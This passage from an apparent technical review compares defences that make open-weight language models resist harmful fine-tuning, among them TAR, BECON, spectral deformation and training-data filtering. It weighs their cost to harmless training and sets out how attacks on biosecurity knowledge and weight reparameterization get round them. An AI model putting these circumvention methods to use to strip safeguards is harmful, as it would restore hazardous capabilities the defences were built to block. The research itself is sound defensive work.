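The same paper demonstrates on a small scale how to test the conditions. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to refuse a few hundred harmful questions while raising its loss on the harmful answers. GPT-4 then graded the model's replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The original model's replies averaged 1.22, and so did the defended model's after 75 steps of harmful training. Adding the defence had barely changed the model's loss on general text, so it appeared both resistant and stable.

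The harmless task was to turn sentences about video games into structured lists of attributes. Without training on this task, the original model had a word-overlap score of only about 0.1 out of 1, so it had plenty of room to improve. The defence seemed to prevent the model from learning the task.

In sample replies from harmful training, the defended model first gave no answer and then produced strings of disconnected words. These replies suggest that it failed to learn harmful behaviour because it could no longer write, and harmless training may have damaged it in a similar way. The team presented this as an illustration of method, not as robust evidence, and some other training settings overcame the defence. Still, it is a clear example of a model that looked undamaged on release but then could not learn.

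Representation noising, a defence from largely the same team, met this condition in Rosati and colleagues' tests. Stronger attacks defeated the defence, so the result shows only that a model can learn harmless tasks well while having limited resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran their economics test on two TAR models:

| Knowledge removed | Economics before | Economics after | Removed knowledge before | Removed knowledge after |
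|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Chemical security | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

Both models improved and regained little of the removed knowledge, but the test had no undefended model for comparison. TAR had already lowered these models' general ability by about 12 points, so some of the improvement may have come from recovering economics knowledge that the safeguard had damaged.

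Economics is also an easy case, because its texts have little in common with those on hazardous biology. Tamirisa and colleagues warn harmless users to keep the removed material out of their training data, which an economist can easily do. A vaccine laboratory might not be able to, and testing whether the model can still learn harmless tasks would be most informative for that kind of user.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, did include an undefended control. They applied their defence, BECON, to a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and then fine-tuned the defended and undefended models on three harmless tasks:

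| Task | Undefended | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (SST2) | 93.90% | 93.50% |
| Sorting news by topic (AG News) | 84.10% | 88.47% |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 18.17% | 15.97% |

The defended model did better than the undefended model on news but scored 2.2 points lower on arithmetic, a drop of about an eighth. The film-review result is not very informative because both models scored close to the best this kind of training usually gives. Nguyen and colleagues used a single random seed here, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

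The lower arithmetic score could come from ability the model had already lost before fine-tuning, from slower learning, or from both. By then, BECON had lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, from 59.0% to 55.3%. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.1%. Scores on the three fine-tuning tasks before training would help separate the two causes.

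### What a fair comparison needs

The apparent accuracy loss depends heavily on which model BECON is compared with. The undefended model in the table had no safety training. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a model with ordinary safety training reached only 12.23% on the same arithmetic task when its training data contained nothing harmful. BECON's 15.97% is 2.2 points below the undefended model and 3.7 points above the safety-trained one. Both comparisons are legitimate, because the first measures the accuracy lost by making a model safe at all, and the second measures the effect of adding tamper resistance to a model that its developer would have trained to be safe anyway.

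A defended model may also need different training settings from an ordinary one. Settings chosen for the undefended model could make the defended one look untrainable when a small adjustment would let it learn. Searching for good settings only on the defended model biases the comparison in its favour. A fair test gives both models the same task, data, number of steps and number of attempts at finding good settings. The researcher also needs to tune the harmful attacks as thoroughly as the harmless training. Otherwise a defence can look selective because the researcher tuned the attack badly.

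A single score at the end of training is not enough either, because the trainability condition also concerns speed. If both models eventually reach the same score, the final score gives no hint that one took five times as long. For a given task, let T be the number of steps the undefended model needs to reach a set score and T* the number the defended model needs. The selectivity of a defence is then

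$$\frac{T^{*}_{\text{harmful}}/T_{\text{harmful}}}{T^{*}_{\text{harmless}}/T_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

Suppose a safeguard raises the time to learn a harmful task from 10 steps to 100, and a harmless one from 50 steps to 100. The slowdowns are 10 and 2, so the selectivity, which is their ratio, is 5. A safeguard that slows all learning tenfold has a selectivity of 1. Repeating the 2026 recovery-time tests on a harmless task would show how much of TAR's slowdown was selective.

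*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing on tasks the model does badly before training, because a large expected gain makes a loss of trainability easy to see. Repeated runs are also necessary. When Nguyen and colleagues used three random seeds to attack a model protected by representation noising, the share of harmful replies ranged from 9.6% to 46.2%. The results of harmless training on a defended model could vary as much.

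### Curvature and the speed of learning

A defender can slow an attacker by changing the shape of the loss around the released weights. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how strongly the loss curves in each direction. Its condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest.

Take a loss with two weights whose best values are both zero:

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\big(h_1w_1^2+h_2w_2^2\big),\qquad h_1\ge h_2>0.$$

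The curvatures are h₁ and h₂, and κ is h₁/h₂. Gradient descent uses the same learning rate η in both directions, so each step multiplies w₁ by 1 − ηh₁ and w₂ by 1 − ηh₂. If η exceeds 2/h₁, each step overshoots so far in the steep direction that w₁ grows in magnitude. With η = 1/h₁, one step reduces w₁ to zero but only multiplies w₂ by 1 − 1/κ.

When κ is 1, one step solves the problem. When κ is 16, it takes 36 steps to reduce the error in w₂ to a tenth of its original size. When κ is 1,600, it takes 3,683. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to κ.

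Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, built a theory of immunization on the general form of this result. For a loss whose curvature is positive in every direction, gradient descent with a suitable fixed learning rate satisfies

$$\|w_t-w^{*}\|^2\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{t}\,\|w_0-w^{*}\|^2,$$

where w₀ is the starting point, w* the best solution and w_t the position after *t* steps. Their aim was to make κ large for a harmful task and keep it small for a harmless one.

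### Two tasks with one feature extractor

To make the problem solvable, Zheng and colleagues assumed a very simple model and a very simple attack. The released model is a feature extractor, a square matrix θ that turns an input x into features xᵀθ. The attacker leaves θ alone and trains only a linear layer w on top of the features, a method known as linear probing. If X_H contains the harmful training inputs and Y the outputs the attacker wants, the attacker minimises

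$$\|X_H\theta w-Y\|^2.$$

Up to a constant factor, which does not affect κ, the Hessian of this loss is θᵀK_Hθ, where K_H = X_HᵀX_H. K_H measures how much the harmful inputs vary in each direction. A harmless task with inputs X_P has the Hessian θᵀK_Pθ, where K_P = X_PᵀX_P. Both Hessians contain the same θ, so any change the developer makes to θ to slow training on one task also affects training on the other.

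Write κ_H and κ_P for the condition numbers of the two Hessians, and κ(K) for the condition number of a matrix K. In this setting, a model counts as immunized if it meets three requirements:

- κ_H is much larger than κ(K_H), so the harmful task is much harder to learn from the model's features than from the raw inputs.
- κ_P is no larger than κ(K_P), so the harmless task is no harder to learn than from the raw inputs.
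- The model can still do the harmless task about as well as before.

These are versions of resistance, trainability and stability. Generalization is missing, because the definition concerns one harmful dataset that the developer already has.

The last requirement is easy to meet here. If θ is invertible, a linear layer can undo its effect on the features, so the best achievable accuracy is the same for every such θ. The safeguard therefore causes no capability loss in this model and affects only learning speed. Any conflict between safety and usefulness must appear as a conflict between κ_H and κ_P.

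### A limit on selectivity

The definitions imply a general limit on how far apart κ_H and κ_P can be. Zheng and colleagues do not state it, but it takes only a few lines to derive. Assume that θ is invertible and that K_P and K_H have full rank, meaning that each set of inputs varies at least a little in every direction. Define

$$Q=K_P^{-1/2}K_HK_P^{-1/2},\qquad A=K_P^{1/2}\theta.$$

The harmless Hessian is then AᵀA, and the harmful one is AᵀQA. For any direction v of length 1, the curvature of the harmless loss is ‖Av‖². The curvature of the harmful loss lies between two multiples of it:

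$$\lambda_{\min}(Q)\,\|Av\|^2\;\le\;v^{\top}A^{\top}QA\,v\;\le\;\lambda_{\max}(Q)\,\|Av\|^2,$$

where λ_min(Q) and λ_max(Q) are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Q. The largest harmful curvature is therefore at most λ_max(Q) times the largest harmless one, and the smallest harmful curvature is at least λ_min(Q) times the smallest harmless one. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\kappa_H\;\le\;\kappa\big(K_P^{-1/2}K_HK_P^{-1/2}\big)\cdot\kappa_P.$$

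The factor κ(Q) depends only on the data, so the developer cannot change it. It measures how differently the harmful and harmless inputs vary. Specifically, κ(Q) is the largest ratio of harmful to harmless variation in any direction, divided by the smallest such ratio. A developer can always reach the limit by choosing θ = K_P^(−1/2), which makes κ_P = 1 and κ_H = κ(Q).

Consider two features. The harmless inputs vary more in the first and the harmful inputs more in the second:

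$$K_P=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

With raw inputs, both tasks have a condition number of 4. If the developer doubles the second feature, θ becomes diag(1, 2), the matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The harmless Hessian becomes diag(4, 4), with κ_P = 1, and the harmful Hessian becomes diag(1, 16), with κ_H = 16. Since Q is diag(1/4, 4), κ(Q) is also 16, so the example reaches the limit.

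The next table adds a more aggressive choice of θ. The last two columns give the number of steps needed to reduce the error in the flattest direction to a tenth of its initial value, with the learning rate set to one over the largest curvature.

| θ | κ_P | κ_H | Steps, harmless task | Steps, harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1), raw inputs | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| diag(1, 2) | 1 | 16 | 1 | 36 |
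| diag(1, 20) | 100 | 1,600 | 230 | 3,683 |

Moving from raw inputs to diag(1, 2) helps the harmless user and hinders the attacker, so there is no trade-off up to this point. Beyond it, κ_H can grow only if κ_P grows at least in proportion. Compared with the second choice, the third requires about 100 times as many steps from the attacker and 230 times as many from the harmless user.

If K_H equals K_P, Q is the identity matrix and κ(Q) is 1. The two condition numbers are then equal for every θ, so selectivity is impossible. It is also impossible if one matrix is a multiple of the other.

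Zheng and colleagues explain the conflict by the angles between the two datasets' main directions of variation. They state that if these directions line up perfectly, no θ can maximise κ_H and minimise κ_P at once. But tasks with aligned directions can still be separable. With K_P = diag(100, 1) and K_H = diag(2, 1), both datasets vary most in the first feature, yet choosing θ = diag(1, 10) lowers κ_P from 100 to 1 and raises κ_H from 2 to 50. Selectivity is impossible when the datasets vary in the same proportions as well as the same directions.

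The matrices K_H and K_P depend only on the inputs, not the labels. Two tasks that predict different labels from the same inputs therefore have identical Hessians, and no choice of θ can slow one more than the other by this measure. Henderson and colleagues' experiment had this structure, since profession and gender were both predicted from the same biographies. Their defence still worked, which does not contradict the limit because a deep network can discard information that an invertible θ would keep. The limit applies to slowing a task down, not to removing the knowledge it needs.

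Real data may also allow far more selectivity than the small example. With thousands of features, a single direction in which the two datasets differ sharply is enough to make κ(Q) very large. If the harmless inputs do not vary in some direction that the harmful task uses, K_P lacks full rank and the limit does not apply. The developer can then shrink that direction by any amount without slowing the harmless task.

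But a developer who releases a model does not know which harmless tasks people will want to teach it. The limit applies to each task separately, and it is tightest for the harmless task whose inputs most resemble the harmful ones. For example, a safeguard against hazardous virology might make ordinary virology slow to learn without affecting how quickly the model learns economics.

### Selective slowing in experiments

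Zheng and colleagues trained feature extractors with two extra loss terms, one that raises κ_H and one that lowers κ_P. They measured success by the relative immunization ratio, the factor by which κ_H changed divided by the factor by which κ_P changed. A ratio of 1 means no selectivity. On a dataset of house sales with 79 features, predicting the sale price stood in for a harmful task, and predicting the plot size was the harmless task.

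| Method | Change in κ_H | Change in κ_P | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise κ_H only | × 90.0 | × 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA, which simulates the attacker's training | × 7.1 | × 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Raise κ_H and lower κ_P | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | 356 |

The method that only made the harmful task harder to learn increased κ_H the most, but it damaged the harmless task almost as much. Simulating attacks, as TAR does, was not much more selective. The full method increased κ_H much less, but it made the harmless task about 19 times better conditioned than with raw inputs. It succeeded on all 90 pairs of handwritten-digit tasks, with an average ratio of 70.

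The theory does not cover deep networks, but Zheng and colleagues tried the method on two that were pretrained on ImageNet. As stand-ins for harmful tasks, they used recognising car models and identifying the country where a photograph was taken. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the ratios were 3.5 for cars and 8.7 for countries, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4% and 65.0% respectively. For a vision transformer, the ratios were 34.5 and 41.3, and accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.8% and 83.2%.

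The extra training on ImageNet, rather than the immunization, probably explains much of that rise, because most of the rival methods also raised the transformer's accuracy, including some that gave no selective protection. The loss on ResNet-18 is similarly harder to interpret because all the methods lowered its accuracy to some extent.

These experiments give only narrow evidence that the models can still learn harmless tasks. The deep networks were tested on ImageNet, which they had already learned, rather than on a new task that a user might want to teach them. The attacker could train only a final linear layer, whereas someone who downloads a model can change all of it.

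### Why a large condition number is not enough

Nguyen and colleagues object that the theory starts from an upper bound on how far the attacker can be from the best solution after *t* steps. A large κ makes this bound shrink slowly, but the attacker may progress much faster than the bound guarantees. They consider a large κ necessary but not sufficient for slow learning.

The two-weight loss shows how this can happen. Suppose the curvatures are 16 and 1, so that κ is 16, and both weights start at 1, which gives a loss of 8.5. One step with a learning rate of 1/16 removes the error in the steep direction and leaves 15/16 of the error in the flat one. This cuts the loss by about 95%, to 0.44. Bringing the second weight close to zero would take many more steps, but an attacker who only needs a low loss doesn't need to take them.

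To describe when harmful training really is slow, Nguyen and colleagues derived a lower bound on the loss that remains. Let L* be the lowest possible harmful loss and σ_max the largest curvature. If κ is above 2 and the learning rate η is at least 1/(κσ_max) and below 2/σ_max, their proof gives, for each step,

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L^{*}\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3}\big(L(\theta_t)-L^{*}\big)\;-\;c\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2,$$

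with c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²). When κ is large, the first term on the right is almost as large as the loss the attacker still has to remove. But the second term allows the loss to fall quickly wherever the gradient is large. The bound guarantees slow progress only if κ is large and the harmful gradients are small, so that the released model sits on a plateau of the harmful loss.

On a plateau, a safe model has not learned the harmful task. Its loss on that task is high but changes little in any nearby direction, so gradient descent makes very little progress. The guarantee holds only while the gradients stay small, and the developer can flatten the loss only around the released weights. An attacker who moves the weights off the plateau may make faster progress. The proof also assumes positive curvature in every direction and plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, and neither assumption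 holds when fine-tuning a language model.

BECON adds both ideas to ordinary safety training, in which the model learns to refuse harmful requests:

$$L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\|g_k\|^2-\lambda_3\max_k\|g_k\|^2.$$

L_align is the loss on refusals. L_plateau measures how much one small step of harmful training would lower the harmful loss, so minimising it flattens the harmful loss around the model's current weights. The last two terms stand in for the condition number κ, because computing the Hessian of a large language model is impractical. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and calculates the gradient g_k for each group. The squared length of a gradient roughly indicates curvature, so making the shortest gradient shorter and the longest one longer should raise κ.

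This objective does not protect the curvature of harmless tasks. In the notation of the linear model, BECON is designed to raise κ_H but does not control κ_P, which was the least selective approach on the house-price data. Nguyen and colleagues' benign fine-tuning results are better than the house-price result would suggest, perhaps because the harmless tasks had little in common with the harmful questions.

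They tested the parts of the method separately on the arithmetic task, with harmful examples making up a fifth of the fine-tuning data. The harmful score is the share of replies to malicious questions that a classifier judged harmful.

| Training before release | Harmful score | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With the condition-number terms | 20.1% | 15.0% |
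| With the plateau term | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| BECON, with both | 3.7% | 15.4% |

In this test the condition-number terms did little by themselves and the plateau did much more, as the theory suggests, but the pattern was not consistent across tests. With film reviews as the harmless task, the condition-number terms alone lowered the harmful score from 36.3% to 12.5%, and adding the plateau lowered it only slightly further, to 11.2%. With news, the plateau made no difference. In the arithmetic version of the test on the newer Qwen3-4B model, the harmful score was 3.1% with the condition-number terms alone and 4.8% with the full method.

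It is also unclear how much BECON changes the condition number of a large model. Nguyen and colleagues directly measured the change only in one small component of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, where κ rose. When they adapted Zheng and colleagues' method to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, it gave no protection. Harmful scores were between 27.8% and 38.6% on the three tasks, slightly worse than with ordinary safety training.

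BECON delayed the damage from an attacker who trains only on harmful examples, but did not prevent it. After the shortest attack, 1.0% of replies from the model protected by BECON were harmful, compared with 42.6% for TAR and 13.0% for representation noising. After the longest attack, the rates were 52.5% for BECON, 54.9% for TAR and 55.8% for representation noising. Booster, an earlier defence that uses a similar plateau term but no curvature theory, had almost the same rates as BECON, at 1.4% after the shortest attack and 51.9% after the longest.

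## 2025 to 2026: two methods that leave released capabilities nearly intact

TAR and BECON change how a model behaves, and both lowered its scores on some general tests. Two other methods largely avoid this. Spectral deformation rewrites a finished model's weights so that it gives the same outputs but becomes very hard to train further. Data filtering keeps hazardous text out of the training data, so the model never learns most of what an unlearning method would have to remove. These methods mainly disadvantage people who want to adapt the model or who need the missing knowledge.

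### Same outputs, different weights

Different sets of weights can compute the same function. A *function-preserving reparameterization* replaces one such set with another, which leaves every output the same but changes how the model responds to further training.

For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might multiply its input x by a and the result by b. Its output is then abx, so only the product ab matters. The weights a = 1 and b = 1 give the same outputs as a = 100 and b = 0.01.

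The two versions respond very differently to training. Suppose the input is 1, the desired output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for b is a(ab − 2), which is 100 times larger in the second version. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the first version's output from 1 to 1.21 and the second's from 1 to about 1,001. Later steps make the second version's error even larger.

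With a learning rate of 0.0001, the second network would avoid this problem and reach the right output in one step. But the same learning rate usually applies to every weight in a model. Suppose a third weight, c, starts at 0, should be 1, and adds ½(c − 1)² to the loss. Its error falls to a tenth in 22 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but takes 23,025 steps to do so at 0.0001. Rewriting the first two weights has made the largest curvature of the loss at the starting point 10,000 times larger without changing any outputs.

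### How spectral deformation works

Rosati and colleagues apply this idea to the weight matrices of large models. Any weight matrix θ can be written as

$$\theta = U\Sigma V^{\top},$$

where U and V only rotate or reflect their inputs, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of *singular values*. Each singular value is the factor by which the layer stretches its input in one direction. Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, has two steps:

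1. Multiply the layer's largest singular values by a large number α. This turns Σ into Σ̃ and the layer into θ′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ.
2. Insert a new layer directly after it, with weights UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ. This layer shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

Together, the two layers compute

$$\big(U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}\big)\big(U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}\big)=U\Sigma V^{\top}=\theta,$$

because UᵀU is the identity matrix and the two copies of Σ̃ cancel. The rest of the model receives the same numbers as before. The extra layer is necessary because most language models apply a nonlinear function between their existing layers, which would distort the correction if the developer put it in a neighbouring layer.

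To connect this change to training speed, Rosati and colleagues proved a lower limit on the loss's largest curvature. In simplified form, it is

$$\sigma_1(H)\;\ge\;c\,\sigma_1(\theta'),$$

where H is the Hessian and σ₁ means the largest singular value. The factor c depends on the surrounding layers and on how closely the inflated direction lines up with the directions they use. If the alignment is poor, c can be very small. Inflating many singular values in several layers makes it more likely that some of them line up well.

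An attacker then has no good learning rate. Training diverges at ordinary rates, as in the two-weight network, and rates low enough to keep it stable make the updates too small to have any useful effect.

Rosati and colleagues chose curvature after considering two other ways to slow an attacker. The first is to trap the model at a point where the harmful loss is high and gradient descent cannot escape, but such points are rare and finding them is computationally intractable. The second is to move the weights far from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks, and methods meant to increase this distance have not worked.

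### Strong resistance and almost unchanged test scores

The main experiment used a Llama-3.1-8B model from which ELM had already removed biosecurity knowledge. Rosati and colleagues inflated 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Without this change, the model's biosecurity score rose above 60% after 20 steps at the fastest training setting. When they multiplied the singular values by 10,000, every run at all five training settings broke down within about 20 steps. The model's perplexity at least doubled, and its average biosecurity score stayed below 23%, no better than guessing.

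Smaller multipliers were less reliable and could help the attacker. In a separate test on removing refusals, the unmodified model's harmfulness rose above 60% after 293 steps under one training setting. With a multiplier of 1,000, this took about 33 steps, although at least one run also damaged the model. The result fits Nguyen and colleagues' objection that a large condition number still allows fast progress where gradients are large. One million was the only multiplier tested that made every run in this test break down.

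The method also worked on the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, where deforming ten layers took less than 15 seconds. Three optimisers designed to adapt to curvature also failed once the multiplier was high enough.

The next table shows by how many percentage points spectral deformation changed scores on four general tests. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

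| Multiplier | MMLU | WinoGrande | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| 100,000 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 billion | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

Every change would be zero in exact arithmetic, so these small differences are presumably rounding errors. Spectral deformation removes no knowledge, so a developer who wants to remove some must first use another method, such as ELM, and accept its capability loss, which these differences do not include.

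### Where the cost of spectral deformation lies

The largest drawback is that the model can no longer learn anything by ordinary training. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that the deformation slows training on all data, harmful or not. They count the defence as successful if an attack ruins the model. That makes sense when the person training it is an attacker, but a hospital that tried to fine-tune the model on its own records would ruin it too. Spectral deformation meets the stability condition for an immunized model almost perfectly but completely fails the trainability condition. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions could target the singular values that matter most for particular data.

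The inserted layers also make the model larger and slower to run. Deforming every layer of one model grew it from 360 million parameters to 876 million. The increase is much smaller if the developer deforms only a few layers. For a layer with 4,096 outputs, the inserted matrix has about 17 million parameters, so five such matrices would enlarge an eight-billion-parameter model by about 1%.

The method has another drawback, which the paper presents only as an advantage. Many people who download open-weight models use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Rosati and colleagues tested simple quantization as a possible attack and found that it immediately made the deformed model numerically unstable. Someone who only wanted to run the model on a laptop could have the same problem. The benchmark scores don't reflect this because they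 were measured at the model's original precision.

Despite these drawbacks, the method provides only limited security, because an attacker who understands it can undo it with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for settings without a determined attacker, for instance to stop users from removing safeguards by accident, though it would do this by preventing them from fine-tuning the model at all.

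### Filtering hazardous text before training

Most safeguards try to hide or remove knowledge after a model has learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it at all. They reasoned that an attacker would need much more training to teach a model something new than to restore something it had once learned.

Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers related to the WMDP biosecurity questions. Any document containing at least two of these terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier evaluated its content. More than 90% of documents skipped the second stage, which saved computation. Building and running the full filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

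O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific and instructional text than the rest. The strong filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the final part. The weak filter did the same to the main data, but in the final part the classifier could restore flagged documents, so the filter removed only about 5%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that all the models trained on the same amount.

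Three other language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biosecurity questions from the answer choices alone, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. To measure these models' biosecurity knowledge more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also used a second format in which the model is never shown the choices together and is scored on which answer it assigns the highest probability. Guessing gives 25% in both formats.

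| Training data | Biosecurity, choices shown | Biosecurity, choices hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |

PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The weak filter had almost no effect on MMLU, while the strong filter lowered it by 1.7 points, or nearly 9% of the unfiltered model's score above chance. Some of that drop may come from the biology questions in MMLU. The 7-point rise on LAMBADA is probably not a benefit of filtering, because that score also changed by 8 to 10 points when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on multiple-choice questions. Each row reports only one model,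 so small differences could be due to chance.

The models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored above 50% on the full biosecurity test, where Llama 3.1 8B scores 72%. Filtering could damage advanced abilities in stronger models, and these tests would not detect it because the tested models never had those abilities.

### Resistance and harmless training

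O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biothreats. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid representation rerouting, the main alternative they tested.

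They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They argue that suitable data might be a bigger obstacle than computation. The relatively harmless WMDP material cost more than $200,000 to make, and text on the real hazards could be harder to produce.

Unlike spectral deformation, filtering does not obstruct harmless training. A check that O'Brien and colleagues ran for another purpose offers some evidence of this. They fine-tuned an unfiltered model and a filtered one on the same 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their word list flagged. LAMBADA scores rose by 9.7 points in the unfiltered model and 7.6 in the filtered one, while MMLU scores fell by 2.1 and 3.2 points respectively. The two models responded similarly, although this was not a test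 of how fast they could learn a new task.

### What filtering takes from legitimate users

A model trained without dual-use biology is less useful to people who work on vaccines, infectious disease or public health. The general tests barely measure this loss. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately, but left out the virology and medical genetics questions because they overlap with the material the filter was meant to remove. A virologist could try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, but would probably find this as hard as an attacker would, since both would need much the same texts.

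The filters also removed a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of its flags were correct. More than a third of the test documents were on the target topics. Such documents are much rarer on the web, so the share of correct flags must be lower there.

Even the more selective weak filter made obvious mistakes. A sample of the documents it removed included a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a question about protecting software from copying. It also removed a review of the causes of Crohn's disease and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. O'Brien and colleagues think better classifiers could reduce these errors. But even a perfect classifier would remove hazardous knowledge that some people need for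 legitimate work.

Filtering also has to happen before training, so the developer must retrain the model from the beginning to extend the filter to another subject or correct a mistake in it. All the training runs for these small research models together cost about $476,000, and training a leading model would cost far more.

### Information in the prompt

Filtering affects what a model knows but not its ability to read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of a language model and asked them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. An attacker could make up for some of the missing knowledge by giving the model documents or a search engine. This may add little danger, since someone who can find the documents could also read them without the model.

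Adding representation rerouting made the filtered models much worse at using such passages, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Rerouting would also hinder a doctor who asked the model to summarise a paper on the same subject.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful replies. They suggest that a model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory technique, and that filtering can remove the few documents containing them. A model doesn't need such facts to be rude or willing to help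 with a harmful request.

### The October 2026 challenge

The filtered model's resistance may depend on how an attacker trains it. In the recovery-time tests from February 2026, Rosati and colleagues found that its biosecurity score passed 60% after an average of 126 steps at the fastest setting, far fewer than 10,000. The figure for TAR was 66, but the filtered model was not a version of Llama, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

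In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) posed a more direct challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They applied function-preserving reparameterization, which changes a model's weights without changing its outputs, to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote the strongly filtered model's weights to make it learn faster and the unfiltered model's weights to make it learn more slowly. Both changes took very little computation. They then fine-tuned all four versions on biosecurity questions for 293 updates and tested them on 100 held-out questions.

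| Model | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With its original weights, the filtered model took slightly longer to recover than the unfiltered one. Rewriting the filtered model's weights removed this difference, and rewriting the unfiltered model's weights reversed it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may contribute little or nothing to tamper resistance once they account for the form of the weights. They limit this conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

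The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion. The experiment used three random seeds, which changed only the order of the training questions, and a single short training budget. Accuracy was recorded every 25 updates, so the original difference between 125 and 150 updates is one measurement interval. With 100 held-back questions, each score has a sampling error of about 5 points.

The filtered model also improved less on held-back questions than on training questions, where gains are weaker evidence because a model can memorise the answers. Rewriting the filtered model raised its held-back score from 45.3% to 54.0%, which closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap. The remaining 6 points could be chance, or could reflect knowledge that the model still lacked.

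The attack also differed from the one in the original study. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text, while Rosati and colleagues trained on the kind of question used in the test. Their pool of 1,273 questions included the 405 that models can answer from the choices alone, so part of the recovered score may come from better guessing. The experiment therefore does not show that rewriting the weights would overcome the models' resistance to 10,000 steps of training on scientific text. However, O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other attacks would probably elicit more capability from their models.

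The comparison also omits the most important case for security, in which an attacker rewrites either model to learn as fast as possible. Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model. If the unfiltered model can be sped up too, filtering could still give an advantage. To measure that advantage, researchers would need to search for the fastest version of each model, then train both on the same scientific text for at least as long as in the original study.

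## 2025 to 2026: which impossibility arguments carry over to weights

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on their artificial task, a robust classifier cannot be as accurate as the best ordinary one. There is no comparable proof for tamper-resistant language models. Two papers from 2026 prove limits for weights, but the limits are on how much security a defence can provide, not on how capable the defended model can be. The arguments about images are hard to carry over because an attacker who can change a model's weights is very different from one who can change a few pixels.

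### Two different attackers

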